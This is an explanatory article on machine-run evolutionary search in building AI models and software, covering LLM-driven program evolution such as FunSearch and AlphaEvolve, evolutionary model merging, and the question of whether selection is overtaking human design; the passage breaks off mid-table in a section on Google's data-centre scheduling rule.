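# Automated evolutionary search in building AI models and software as an early sign of selection overtaking human design

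## What a machine-run search loop is and what it could indicate

In automated evolutionary search, a machine builds software or AI models by making many versions, scoring each one, and making the next versions from those that scored well. People usually write the scoring test, but the machine produces the winning version, which may work in ways they did not foresee. The method goes back to the genetic algorithms of the 1960s, but it long had trouble with complicated programs. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have changed that because they can write the new versions. Google uses a scheduling rule from one such system, AlphaEvolve, to help run its computing clusters. In a research project called the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code in a similar loop.

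Such cases raise the possibility that selection is starting to take over from human design in building AI. Whether they support that conclusion depends on what the machine does in these loops and what people still do.

### Variation, heredity and selection

Evolution needs three conditions, none of which requires living matter. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and the differences must affect how many offspring each individual leaves (selection). A breeder who wants fast dogs lets only the fastest of each litter have puppies, and after enough generations the whole line runs faster, even if the breeder knows nothing about muscle or bone.

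In an invented software example, the task is to find a rule that tells whether a year is a leap year. The evaluator, the program that turns performance into a score, has a list of ten years with the correct answers: 1900, 1999, 2000, 2001, 2002, 2004, 2010, 2012, 2023 and 2100. Only 2000, 2004 and 2012 are leap years. A rule earns one point for each year it classifies correctly. The search starts with three rules, written as programs A, B and C.

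| Program | Rule for a leap year | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No year qualifies | Start | 7 |
| B | Divisible by 4 | Start | 8 |
| C | Any even year | Start | 6 |
| D | Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | Variant of B | 9 |
| E | Divisible by 4 or by 10 | Variant of B | 7 |

B has the highest score of the starting programs, so the machine picks it as the parent and makes two altered copies, D and E. It discards E and adds D to A, B and C in the archive, the stored collection from which it picks later parents. D is the likely parent in the next round, and a variant that adds "unless also divisible by 400" scores 10. The test for divisibility by 4 has passed unchanged from B to D to the final rule, and this chain of parents is the final rule's lineage.

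Real runs follow the same pattern on a larger scale. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs of 100 rounds each, on problems from mathematics and competitive programming. The median lineage from the starting program to the best one was six steps in mathematics and four in competitive programming, and most of the other variants were dead ends.

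### What a language model adds

Program D altered B in a sensible place, which random changes to code seldom do. In genetic programming, the older line of research that evolves computer programs, a typical mutation replaces a random piece of a program with another random piece. A small enough change to a neural network's weights has a small effect because the weights are continuous numbers, but changing a single symbol in code can ruin a program.

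In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared random mutation with mutation by a language model. They planted up to five bugs in a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, then counted how often a single mutation fixed every bug. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with each added bug, and with five bugs it was zero in 100,000 trials. A small language model trained on programmers' edits from GitHub could fix all five at once. The team then used the model in a loop that started from one mediocre hand-written design for a simulated walking robot. The loop produced hundreds of thousands of working robot programs, although the model had not been trained on that domain.

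*Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), attributes this to two abilities. Training on code and technical writing gives a model a stock of known strategies. A model can also read a list of earlier candidates with their scores, infer what the better ones have in common, and extrapolate. Neither random mutation nor biological evolution can do these things, and the contrast matters to people who worry about evolving AI. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, stresses that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. But the same abilities also give a reason to doubt that selection is overtaking human design. If the variants come from a model that has absorbed decades of human programming, a good deal of human design enters the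 loop before any selection takes place.

The model works from a parent program and an instruction. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), an open-source system for evolving programs, uses three kinds of instruction: make a targeted edit to a few lines, rewrite the whole program, or combine two programs from the archive. Users can mark blocks of code as off limits, and the software checks that rewrites leave them unchanged. *ELMER* (2026) trains the model to make a small, medium or large change on request, with size measured by how differently the program then behaves. When trials were limited, the trained model searched more efficiently than a method that made random changes to the program's syntax tree.

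Language models also repeat themselves, which limits the variation they supply. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a model mutate a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so there was no selection. They counted structural forms, treating two programs as the same if they differed only in details such as "left" for "right". The median chain passed through about 10 forms, compared with about 143 for random mutation under the same conditions. Results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one form, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on reached 225. The experiment used one small artificial programming language, and the comparison between models rested on single runs, so the exact numbers may not carry over to ordinary code. Still, the result helps explain why many of these systems deliberately preserve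 variety. *ShinkaEvolve*, for instance, measures how similar a new program is to those in its archive and, when the similarity is very high, has a second language model judge whether the difference is meaningful.

### Which processes count as a search loop

In the strict sense, a search loop has a population or an archive, changes that pass from parent to child, and repeated selection, and a machine runs all of it. This follows Pelleriti and colleagues' definition of an evolutionary coding agent, except that a language model need not write the variants. A loop can also produce them by other means, such as model merging, which combines the weights or layers of existing AI models into a new one.

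Heredity is the condition that most clearly separates such loops from other uses of AI. In *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), a mutation starts from a parent that already has a score, and each child's record includes its parent and the edit that produced it. Each child must be run to get its own score rather than inheriting its parent's, because code that worked well in one program may do harm in another.

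The broad sense also includes two other kinds of process. The first is a loop that holds a single current version, tries a change, and keeps or rejects it. *Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process* describes a simple version. The procedure adds random amounts to the connections of a small neural network to make one variant, subtracts the same amounts to make another, runs all three networks on a stream of 100 symbols, and continues with whichever has the smallest error. The leap-year search would be of this kind if it kept only its best rule. The second kind is architecture search, in which a machine tries different layouts for a neural network, such as different numbers and types of layers. Only some architecture searches keep a population, which is a reason to count them separately.

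Ordinary training falls outside both senses. Nearly every modern AI model gets its abilities from gradient training, which calculates the direction in which changing each weight would reduce the error, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. This adjusts a single model and involves no choice between variants. If it counted as selection, nearly every neural network in use would count as evolved, and there would be no point in asking whether the share of evolved systems is growing.

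Code that an AI model writes in one pass also doesn't count as the product of a search loop, because the model worked from a task description, not from an earlier version that had been scored. Coding agents that test and repair their own work are harder to classify. An agent that edits a program, measures its speed and keeps the edit only if the program got faster is running a search loop in the broad sense, while one that corrects a typing error because the program would not start is finishing its first draft. These cases are hard to separate in practice, which adds some uncertainty to any estimate of how much software comes from search loops.

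### Five decisions in every loop

To say that "a machine designed it" runs together several decisions that different parties can make.

| Decision | What it settles | In the leap-year search |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What a variant must do well at (the fitness criterion) | Tell leap years from other years |
| Evaluator | How a program turns that criterion into a score | One point for each correct answer on ten listed years |
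| Making of variants | Who or what changes the parent, and within which limits | Two altered copies of the parent's rule |
| Choice of parents | Which stored versions have offspring | The highest score wins |
| Release | Whether the result goes into use | Someone installs the rule in a calendar program |

The goal and the evaluator are easy to confuse, but a program can satisfy the evaluator without meeting the goal. Suppose the person who wrote the leap-year test had left out the year 2000. Program D would then score nine out of nine, and the search would stop with a rule that gets 2000 and 2400 wrong. The goal would be the same as before, but the loop responds only to the evaluator.

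Machines now make almost all the variants, but within limits that people set. Lehman and colleagues gave their model three instructions, such as a request for a small change to the walking function, and fixed how often the loop would use each. These systems usually choose parents with a formula that their developers wrote in advance. That has begun to change. EvoX, one of the four systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, adapts its search strategy while it runs.

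The evaluator also determines where the method can be used. Peran and colleagues observe that most successes so far are in problems with fast and reliable scoring, such as packing, routing and scheduling, and that nobody has yet shown similar success where scoring is expensive or noisy. A loop may need hundreds or thousands of scores, so it is well suited to making code run faster, which can be timed in seconds, and poorly suited to deciding whether a product is worth building.

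Some of these decisions are stronger evidence than others. A machine that writes the variants takes over some of the design work, but whoever set the goal still determines the purpose. It would be a much larger change if the goal came from a machine or from no one.

### Breeders, ecosystems and two questions

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels name the two ends of this range in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criterion and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls, and whatever is good at getting itself copied spreads, even if nobody wants it.

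The leap-year search and dog breeding are both breeder scenarios. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry illustrates the ecosystem scenario with an example from the paper, Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody scores the programs, and parasites appear that live off the others. Because Tierra runs in a sealed environment, it shows what this kind of selection produces, but not that it has begun outside a laboratory. Boudry and the paper's three authors disagree about how close current AI development is to this kind of selection.

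As Boudry notes, controlled breeding and blind evolution both meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, so finding variation, heredity and selection in an AI laboratory does not show which of the two is under way. For this reason, Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction will be of little use to regulators until someone turns it into things they can measure. Their candidates include whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its changes persist in its descendants, and where the selection pressure comes from.

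For AI models and software, the two most important measurements are the share of deployed systems that comes from search loops and how far people still set the fitness criterion in those loops. A system is deployed if it is in regular use in a product, a service or an organisation's own operations, so a research result does not count until somebody puts it to such use.

Both measurements are needed. Search loops could come to produce nearly everything that is deployed while people still set every goal, much as almost every crop in modern farming is the product of selection for what growers want. A small share could matter more if people no longer controlled the criterion in those few cases. Selection would be fully overtaking design only if the share were growing and people were also losing control of the criterion. The cases therefore need to show both how much of what is deployed comes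 from search loops and how far people still decide what the variants must be good at.

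## Evolutionary model merging

Model merging makes a new AI model out of existing ones by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It usually needs no further training, so a computer can build a merge in minutes, try hundreds of ways of mixing the same models, and keep the result that scores best. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, did this in 2024 and obtained models with combinations of skills that none of the originals had. However, many developers merge models with a recipe that a person chose, and those merges are not evidence that selection is taking over from design.

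### Why averaging two models can work

Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks would normally produce a useless model, because weights in the same position may play quite different roles in each network. People mostly merge copies of the same large base model that have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on narrower material such as Japanese text or mathematics problems. Fine-tuning typically changes the weights only a little, so each weight keeps roughly the role it had in the base model.

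*Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) explains this geometrically. In the space of possible weights, large base models often lie in fairly flat regions of low error, and paths of low error connect them to their fine-tuned copies. A model with weights between those of two copies is therefore likely to have low error too. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of training AI agents in stages, gives much the same reason for averaging models with a common starting point. However, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, warn that merging becomes impractical once long and divergent training has moved the copies far from the base, and that the field has no standard measure of whether two models are compatible.

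The usual formula starts from the base and adds a share of what each copy learned:

merged = base + λ₁ × (model 1 − base) + λ₂ × (model 2 − base)

The formula applies to every weight separately, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each model contributes. If they add up to one, the base cancels out and the result is an ordinary weighted average, as *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on models for Thai and finance, shows. An invented example with three weights, where real models have billions, looks like this:

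| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Japanese model | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Merge with both λ at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Merge with both λ at 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| TIES merge at full strength | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With both λ at 0.5, the merge keeps half of each change. With both at 1, it keeps the changes to the first two weights in full, because only one model altered each of them. The changes to the third weight conflict. Japanese training lowered it by 0.10 and mathematics training raised it by 0.20, so the merge raises it by 0.10, which suits neither task.

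TIES, a method from 2023, deals with such conflicts in three steps. It resets the smallest changes to zero, decides for each weight whether the changes point mainly up or mainly down, and averages only those that agree with that direction. In the example, it drops the Japanese model's change to the third weight and keeps the mathematics model's. DARE instead deletes a fixed proportion of each model's changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, so if it deletes half, it doubles the other half. Because each model keeps fewer changes, fewer of them conflict. Practitioners often use DARE first and then TIES.

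All these methods require someone to choose how much each model contributes and what proportion of its changes to keep. *ACLArena* notes that the quality of a merge varies very unevenly with the mixing weights, so good weights are hard to guess.

### Sakana AI's search for recipes

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) automated the choice of these numbers. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. The team wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, and they merged three open models with seven billion weights each, all descended from the base model Mistral-7B. Shisa Gamma was good at Japanese, while WizardMath and Abel were good at mathematics in English. According to Sakana AI (2024), the team had first tried to combine Japanese and mathematics models by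 hand but found no good recipe.

The team used DARE with TIES and gave each of the three models two adjustable numbers, its mixing weight and the share of its changes to keep, so a recipe was six numbers. The researchers also tried separate numbers for different groups of layers but saw no notable improvement, which they attributed to having few test problems.

The optimiser, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), treats each recipe as a point in a space with one dimension per number. It starts with every number at 0.5 and draws a batch of random recipes from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on that point. The machine builds and scores a model for each recipe. CMA-ES then moves the centre of the distribution towards the recipes that scored best and changes its shape. If the good recipes tended to combine a high weight for Shisa Gamma with a low one for Abel,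 the next distribution stretches in that direction. For six numbers, the software's default batch size is nine, so the run of 1,000 trials amounted to about 111 generations.

This is a search loop in the strict sense, although its heredity is unusual. A recipe has no single parent, because the best recipes in one batch together determine where the next batch is sampled. The recipes evolve, and the loop uses each merged model only to score its recipe.

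A merged model's fitness was the share of 1,069 Japanese arithmetic word problems it solved. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The best recipe from the run was then tested on a separate set of 250 problems.

| Model | Japanese mathematics test (% solved) | General Japanese score |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
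| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES merge, no search | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE and TIES merge, no search | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Evolved mixing weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved layer order | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches combined | 55.2 | 66.2 |

Comparing the evolved merge with merges that used settings from a popular tutorial separates the effect of the search from that of merging. DARE and TIES solved 35.2% of the problems with the tutorial's settings and 52.0% with evolved settings, using the same three models. Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned each source model on the 1,069 problems, and the best of these solved 43.2%. On general Japanese tasks, the evolved merge scored higher than one Japanese model ten times its size and slightly lower than another. These models were small by the standards of 2024, when GPT-4 solved 78.8% of the same test, and the scores are now only of historical interest.

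The mixing weights in the winning recipe unexpectedly added up to nearly two, so the recipe amplified what the models had learned instead of averaging it. It also kept far more of the Japanese model's changes than of the others'. Afterwards, the researchers suggested that this was because the Japanese model had gone through much longer additional training, on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of Japanese text, and earlier work had found that randomly discarding changes harms such models.

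The second search kept the weights unchanged and rearranged the layers, the stages through which a model passes its data. Two models of 32 layers each provide 64 layers. If each of 60 steps can use any one of them or be skipped, there are 65⁶⁰ possible routes, a 109-digit number. To make the search manageable, the team lined up all the layers in their original order, placed three copies of this sequence end to end, and let the search switch each of the 192 places on or off. The search also set scaling factors for data passing between layers that were not originally adjacent. CMA-ES ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates.

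On its own, the layer search added only about six points to the best source model's score. When it was used to combine the evolved-weight merge with Shisa Gamma, the score rose from 52.0% to 55.2%. That difference is eight problems out of 250, which could easily be chance, and the combined model was also larger. In a second experiment, with models of 13 billion weights, the search skipped layer 30 of the mathematics model. Removing just that layer from the original model raised its score from 8% to 10%, so part of what the search had found was a layer that hindered the task.

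The team then merged Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA-1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures. The score measured how much an answer overlapped with a reference answer. On 500 general questions in Japanese, LLaVA scored 14.3 and the merge with evolved weights scored 19.7. On 50 questions about Japanese scenes and objects, they scored 41.1 and 51.2. Merging with TIES and no search scored 16.0 and 46.5 on the two sets, so about half of the gain on the Japanese scenes came from merging alone.

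Sakana AI published the language model and the picture model for anyone to download, but publishing a model is not the same as deploying it. Akiba and colleagues recommended the method for quick prototypes and reported that the merged models sometimes gave incoherent answers.

### Evolving the boundaries and the pairings

In the 2024 work, every candidate was a new mixture of the same source models. Abrantes and colleagues, also at Sakana AI, built a system called M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches) in which merged models can be merged again. It keeps an archive of models and repeatedly merges two of them, each time choosing a random split point in the list of weights and a random mixing ratio. If the ratio is 80 to 20, the first parent contributes 80% of the mix before the split and 20% after it. The merged model enters the archive if it performs better than the worst model there. Split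 points accumulate over many rounds, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand which groups of weights should share a mixing ratio.

M2N2 also changes how fitness is calculated, splitting a limited amount of credit for each test question among the models in the archive that answer it correctly. A model gets a whole point if it alone answers a question correctly, but only a tenth of a point if ten models do. A mediocre model with a rare skill can therefore survive. When choosing parents, M2N2 picks the first for its fitness and favours a second that succeeds where the first fails.

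The main language experiment merged WizardMath with AgentEvol, a model trained to carry out tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. Each method had 1,000 evaluations, and the scores are averages over three runs.

| Model or method | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| CMA-ES, one ratio per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
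| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| M2N2 without the pairing rule | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

M2N2 had the best average score, but its merged model lost nearly half of the specialist's mathematical ability. Split points raised the score by more than two points. The pairing rule raised it by less than half a point, which is within the variation between runs. The rule helped more clearly in a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits. M2N2's wide margin over CMA-ES also needs some caution, because CMA-ES had to set 32 ratios here, whereas Akiba and colleagues got their best result with six numbers. Abrantes and colleagues think the grouping of the weights probably explains CMA-ES's low score.

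In another experiment, the team merged four image generators and scored the results only on Japanese captions. The merged model still worked with English captions, and when given the same caption in both languages, it produced more similar pictures than any source model did. The search had not selected for English, so the model must have inherited that ability from its sources.

Shared credit brings M2N2 a little closer to an ecosystem, since a model's fitness depends on which other models are present. But people still wrote the questions and fixed the credit for each, so the models compete for a resource that people supply. The M2N2 paper also speculates, without testing the idea, that models evolving together will stay compatible, because one that drifted too far would have no viable offspring and would die out.

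A population of merged models can also lose diversity. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) studied repeated merging over several generations and found that progress stalls. It proposes measuring how closely related two models are, to help choose pairs that can still improve on each other and decide when to stop merging. Abrantes and colleagues saw the same problem in an ordinary genetic algorithm, whose archive ended up holding only copies of a single solution.

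### Cheaper searches and a tool for everyone

The evolutionary method soon spread beyond Sakana AI. In April 2024, Arcee AI added it as an option in *mergekit*, a widely used open toolkit for merging models. *Evolutionary Model Merging with MergeKit* (Goddard, 2024), by the toolkit's author, explains how to use it. The user lists the models, picks a merging method, and chooses and weights the tasks that measure fitness. CMA-ES then tries about 100 merges by default and saves the best recipe.

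Goddard's example also shows how much the result depends on the list of tasks. Merged models often fail to follow any single prompt format, and a person who merges by hand can correct this by adjusting the weights of particular layers. An optimiser selects for this correction only if the format affects the score. Goddard therefore added a small second task that rewards a model for ending its answer properly.

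Every candidate has to answer the test questions, and *Model Merging* (2026), a long treatment of the field, identifies these repeated evaluations as the part of the evolutionary approach that takes the most computation. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed to measure fitness by a factor of 50, enough to run the search on a single graphics processor. It uses a smaller set of questions and estimates a model's ability from its answers with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty. The merged models keep much of the original performance, but not all of it.

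Automated merging can also use Bayesian optimisation instead of evolution. This method builds a statistical estimate of how the score depends on the recipe and uses it to choose the next trial. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it produces merges of competitive quality with far fewer evaluations, particularly when only the mixing weights need to be set. According to the survey, the strength of evolutionary methods is finding new arrangements of layers. Bayesian optimisation has no population or parents, so an automated search for recipes is not necessarily evolutionary.

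### Overfitting to the test that selects

A search that picks the highest-scoring of many candidates favors lucky ones, so the winning score overestimates the model's ability. Suppose that 1,000 merges all have a true accuracy of 50%, and that luck affects each one's score independently. On a test of 200 questions, the best score will be about 61% by chance alone. On a test of 1,069 questions, it will be about 55%. The effect is smaller in practice because real merges of the same models make similar mistakes. Overfitting can also go beyond luck if the search finds a recipe that suits the test's particular format or subject and little else.

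To avoid reporting an inflated score, researchers can test the final model on problems that played no part in selection. Akiba and colleagues kept their 250 test problems out of the search. They also decided against selecting on the training part of the same collection, because the open mathematics models had already trained on it and early attempts to use it did not work well. Instead, they translated unused problems from the test part and selected on those. Abrantes and colleagues later did select on the training part, with an earlier version of WizardMath. That may have distorted the mathematics scores that guided the search, though their final scores come from separate test problems.

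The evidence on the deeper kind of overfitting is fairly reassuring for these experiments. The evolved mathematics model was better than its Japanese parent at general Japanese, which the loop had not selected for, although the score on one test of logical inference fell from 72.1 to 65.7. The search for mixing weights also adjusted only six numbers, so it could memorise little about the peculiarities of the problems.

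Public leaderboards are a greater risk, because their questions are the same for everyone. In 2024 merged models held many of the top places on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. A project called Automerger, built mainly to collect data about merging, picked two models at random from the top 20 and merged them with a random recipe. A merge that did well could enter the ranking and become a parent itself. Akiba and colleagues predicted that such lineages would overfit to the leaderboard's tests. Goddard declined to use leaderboard scores as a fitness criterion, and Arcee AI strongly recommends in its documentation for *mergekit-evolve* that users define their own tasks. The software does not enforce this, so users can still evolve merges for a high ranking instead of a useful skill.

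### Merges with a recipe that people chose

Technical reports show that AI laboratories merge models when developing products and public releases, usually without evolutionary search. The simplest method averages copies saved at different points in a single training run. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that is a weighted average of the last six saved copies, with more weight on the later ones. A formula set the weights, so there was no selection among variants. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compared several such averages and found small gains in German, but the team still released the unmerged copy.

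A second use is to combine experts, versions of one model that separate teams have trained for different skills. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a model made by averaging two experts equally. The developers also tried spherical interpolation, which blends two models along a curve, but chose the plain average because it scored better on one of two benchmarks. This was a single round of selection between two recipes, with no further models derived from the winner. The merged model beat both parents on two benchmarks and did slightly worse than the better parent on a third.

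Cohere provides the clearest comparison, because its researchers have used both approaches. In *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them*, Khalifa, Tan and colleagues (2024) used CMA-ES to mix 16 versions of a model with 104 billion weights, most of which a developer would normally have thrown away. After 50 trials, the evolved mixtures beat simpler averages by up to 2.2 points on pairs of skills that tend to conflict, such as coding and following instructions, without scoring lower on two tests kept out of the search. Nearly all the versions contributed to the best mixtures, including some that performed poorly on their own and that a person would probably have left out.

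Yet *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model for businesses, says that people searched for the mixing weights by hand. They raised the weight of an expert whose skill was lagging, and also tried many small variations on the best weights so far. Trying these variations resembles a search loop in the broad sense, with people directing it. According to the report, more extensive automatic searches fit poorly with making a product because the team tracked 500 separate measures of quality, and scoring each merge on many of them took far longer than making it. The experts also kept changing, whereas a search for mixing weights usually assumes that they are fixed models.

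More recent practice is consistent with this. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes merging experts in five areas, including web search and scientific reasoning, into a model with 375 billion weights. The merge took a few minutes, too little time to score hundreds of candidates of that size, and was followed by more training to close the remaining gaps. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports that leading developers often train experts and then combine them, either by merging or by other methods such as distillation, in which the experts act as teachers for a single new model. According to the paper, merging is often the weaker method.

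How much an evolutionary search can add depends on where the merged models come from. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that merging recovered 99.0% of the experts' gains in a model with eight billion weights and 87.3% in a smaller one, which leaves a better recipe almost nothing to add in the larger model. The search made a large difference for Akiba and colleagues, who were combining models that unrelated developers had built without intending them to fit together. A laboratory that trains its own experts can make them fit from the start. Cohere did this by starting all its experts from the same model and giving each some training data from the others' fields, after finding that consistency between experts mattered more than the peak performance of any one of them.

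## AlphaEvolve and the programs Google has put into use

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, runs a search loop on computer programs, using Google's Gemini models to write the variants. Google has used a rule from AlphaEvolve to schedule work in its data centres since 2024 at the latest, whereas laboratories that merge models seldom let an evolutionary search decide what they release. Google also reports uses in databases, chip design and the training of Gemini. These are among the clearest cases of evolved artifacts in regular use, although nearly all the figures come from Google or its customers.

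### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. People wrote most of each program, and the evolutionary search changed only one short function that made the key decisions. One test was the cap set problem, in which the goal is to pick as many points of a grid as possible without any three lying on a line. The fixed code repeatedly added the highest-priority point that would not complete a line of three, and the evolving function set the priorities, which were equal for all points at the start. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, although only four of 140 runs reached that size.

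The team also tried online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must be packed into as few containers as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the container where it leaves the least space. Putting a six-litre item into a container with seven litres free, for example, leaves a one-litre gap that probably nothing will ever fill. Starting from best fit, FunSearch arrived at rules that do this only when the item leaves almost no gap, and otherwise pick a container with more room. On the largest simulated test, with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more containers than a theoretical minimum, while the evolved rule used 0.03% more. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) pointed out in *FunSearch*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, that assigning jobs to computers in a data centre is a similar problem.

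FunSearch needed about a million programs from its language model to get these results. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer, according to its white paper, *AlphaEvolve* by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025).

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the loop changes | One function of up to 10 to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to score one program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many specialised chips at once |
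| Programs requested from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a stronger model | None | Better results |
| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |

AlphaEvolve has only thousands of candidates to score, so a user can give each one about 100 hours of computing time. That is long enough to test candidates on real hardware or on a detailed simulation of a working system, which FunSearch's limit of a few minutes per program mostly ruled out.

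### One cycle of the loop

The user first marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change by adding a comment line before and after each part. The marked code is the starting version, which must run but can be crude, and the rest of the program stays fixed. The user also writes the evaluator. The version Google now sells also uses marked blocks. By default it shows the language model only the marked code, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, but users can include the fixed code as well.

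In each cycle, the loop draws a parent program from its database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration. It puts these into a prompt with their scores, the user's description of the problem, any background material such as scientific papers, and a request for an improvement. Users can supply several wordings of an instruction, and the loop picks among them at random to get more varied answers. A language model can also write extra instructions, which the loop evolves in a separate database. With that option on, the system makes the variants and also takes over part of the decision about how to make them.

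Gemini normally answers with edits instead of a whole new program. Each edit quotes the lines to remove and gives their replacements. In an example from the white paper, the parent program trains an image classifier built from three blocks of layers. Gemini writes a short argument that a larger network with more protection against memorising its training images should do better on new ones. Its edits add three blocks and change the training method. In 2025 AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidates quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones.

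The loop applies the edit and tests the child program in stages. A small trial removes programs that do not work, and the rest move on to each harder test only if they did well enough on the earlier ones. Some desirable qualities, such as simplicity, are hard to compute, so a language model can grade them. The loop adds the grade to the other scores or uses it to reject a program. People still choose which qualities count, but when a model grades them, its judgement is part of the evaluator.

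Finally, the loop stores the child with its scores. Many cycles run at the same time without waiting for one another, so there are no fixed generations. One run evolved a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. A series of 15 mutations changed the program's training method, starting values and measure of error. The resulting program found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

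### How the database keeps different programs alive

AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods, islands and MAP-Elites, to stop near-copies of one program from filling its database. Novikov and colleagues do not explain in detail how AlphaEvolve combines them, but FunSearch's islands and the original MAP-Elites show how each works.

FunSearch divides its programs among islands, separate populations that all begin with the same program. Offspring stay on their parents' island, so different islands can develop different ideas. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This gives new ideas some time to improve before they compete with the best programs from other islands, and limits the computing time spent on unsuccessful ones.

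Within an island, FunSearch groups together programs that have identical scores on every test input. It then picks a group at random, with this probability:

probability of group i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the group's score, and the temperature T controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If three groups score 10, 9 and 8 and T is 1, their chances of being chosen are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If T is 0.5, the best group's chance rises to about 87% and the worst group's falls below 2%. FunSearch lowers T as the island fills up and periodically raises it again, so it alternates between refining the best programs and trying others. Within the chosen group, it favours shorter programs.

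MAP-Elites keeps variety by limiting which programs compete. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, use the example of a search for fast robots. The user picks characteristics to vary, such as height and weight, and the algorithm makes a grid with one cell for each combination. Each cell holds only the fastest robot of that height and weight found so far. Suppose the fastest robot overall is short and light and runs at 9 km/h, while the best tall, heavy one runs at 3 km/h. A new tall, heavy robot that runs at 4 km/h still takes over its cell. The basic version picks a cell at random to supply the next parent, so a slow robot of unusual shape is as likely to be chosen as the fastest one. Its offspring may be the best in another cell, so the search can find designs it could not reach by improving the fastest robot alone.

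According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the characteristics can be a program's length and the complexity of its code. A short program can then survive alongside a longer one that scores better. Setting several goals also adds variety. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved the result even when only one of the goals mattered, perhaps because programs that excel at different things give the language model more ideas to work with.

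### The rule that schedules Google's data centres

Google's cluster manager, Borg, decides which machine runs each computing job. Each job needs both processor capacity (CPU) and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its CPU is free, no further job can use that CPU, which engineers call stranded. Borg can reduce this waste by placing jobs so that a machine's CPU and memory run out at about the same time.

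Borg first identifies the machines that can run a job, and a short function then gives each of them a score. An early version of AlphaEvolve evolved this function from the one Google was already using, and arrived at:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

In this formula, c is the job's CPU requirement divided by the machine's free CPU, and m is the same ratio for memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so they penalise a machine on which the job would use up one resource much faster than the other. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. An invented job that needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory shows the effect:

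| Machine | Free before | c | m | Score | Free after |
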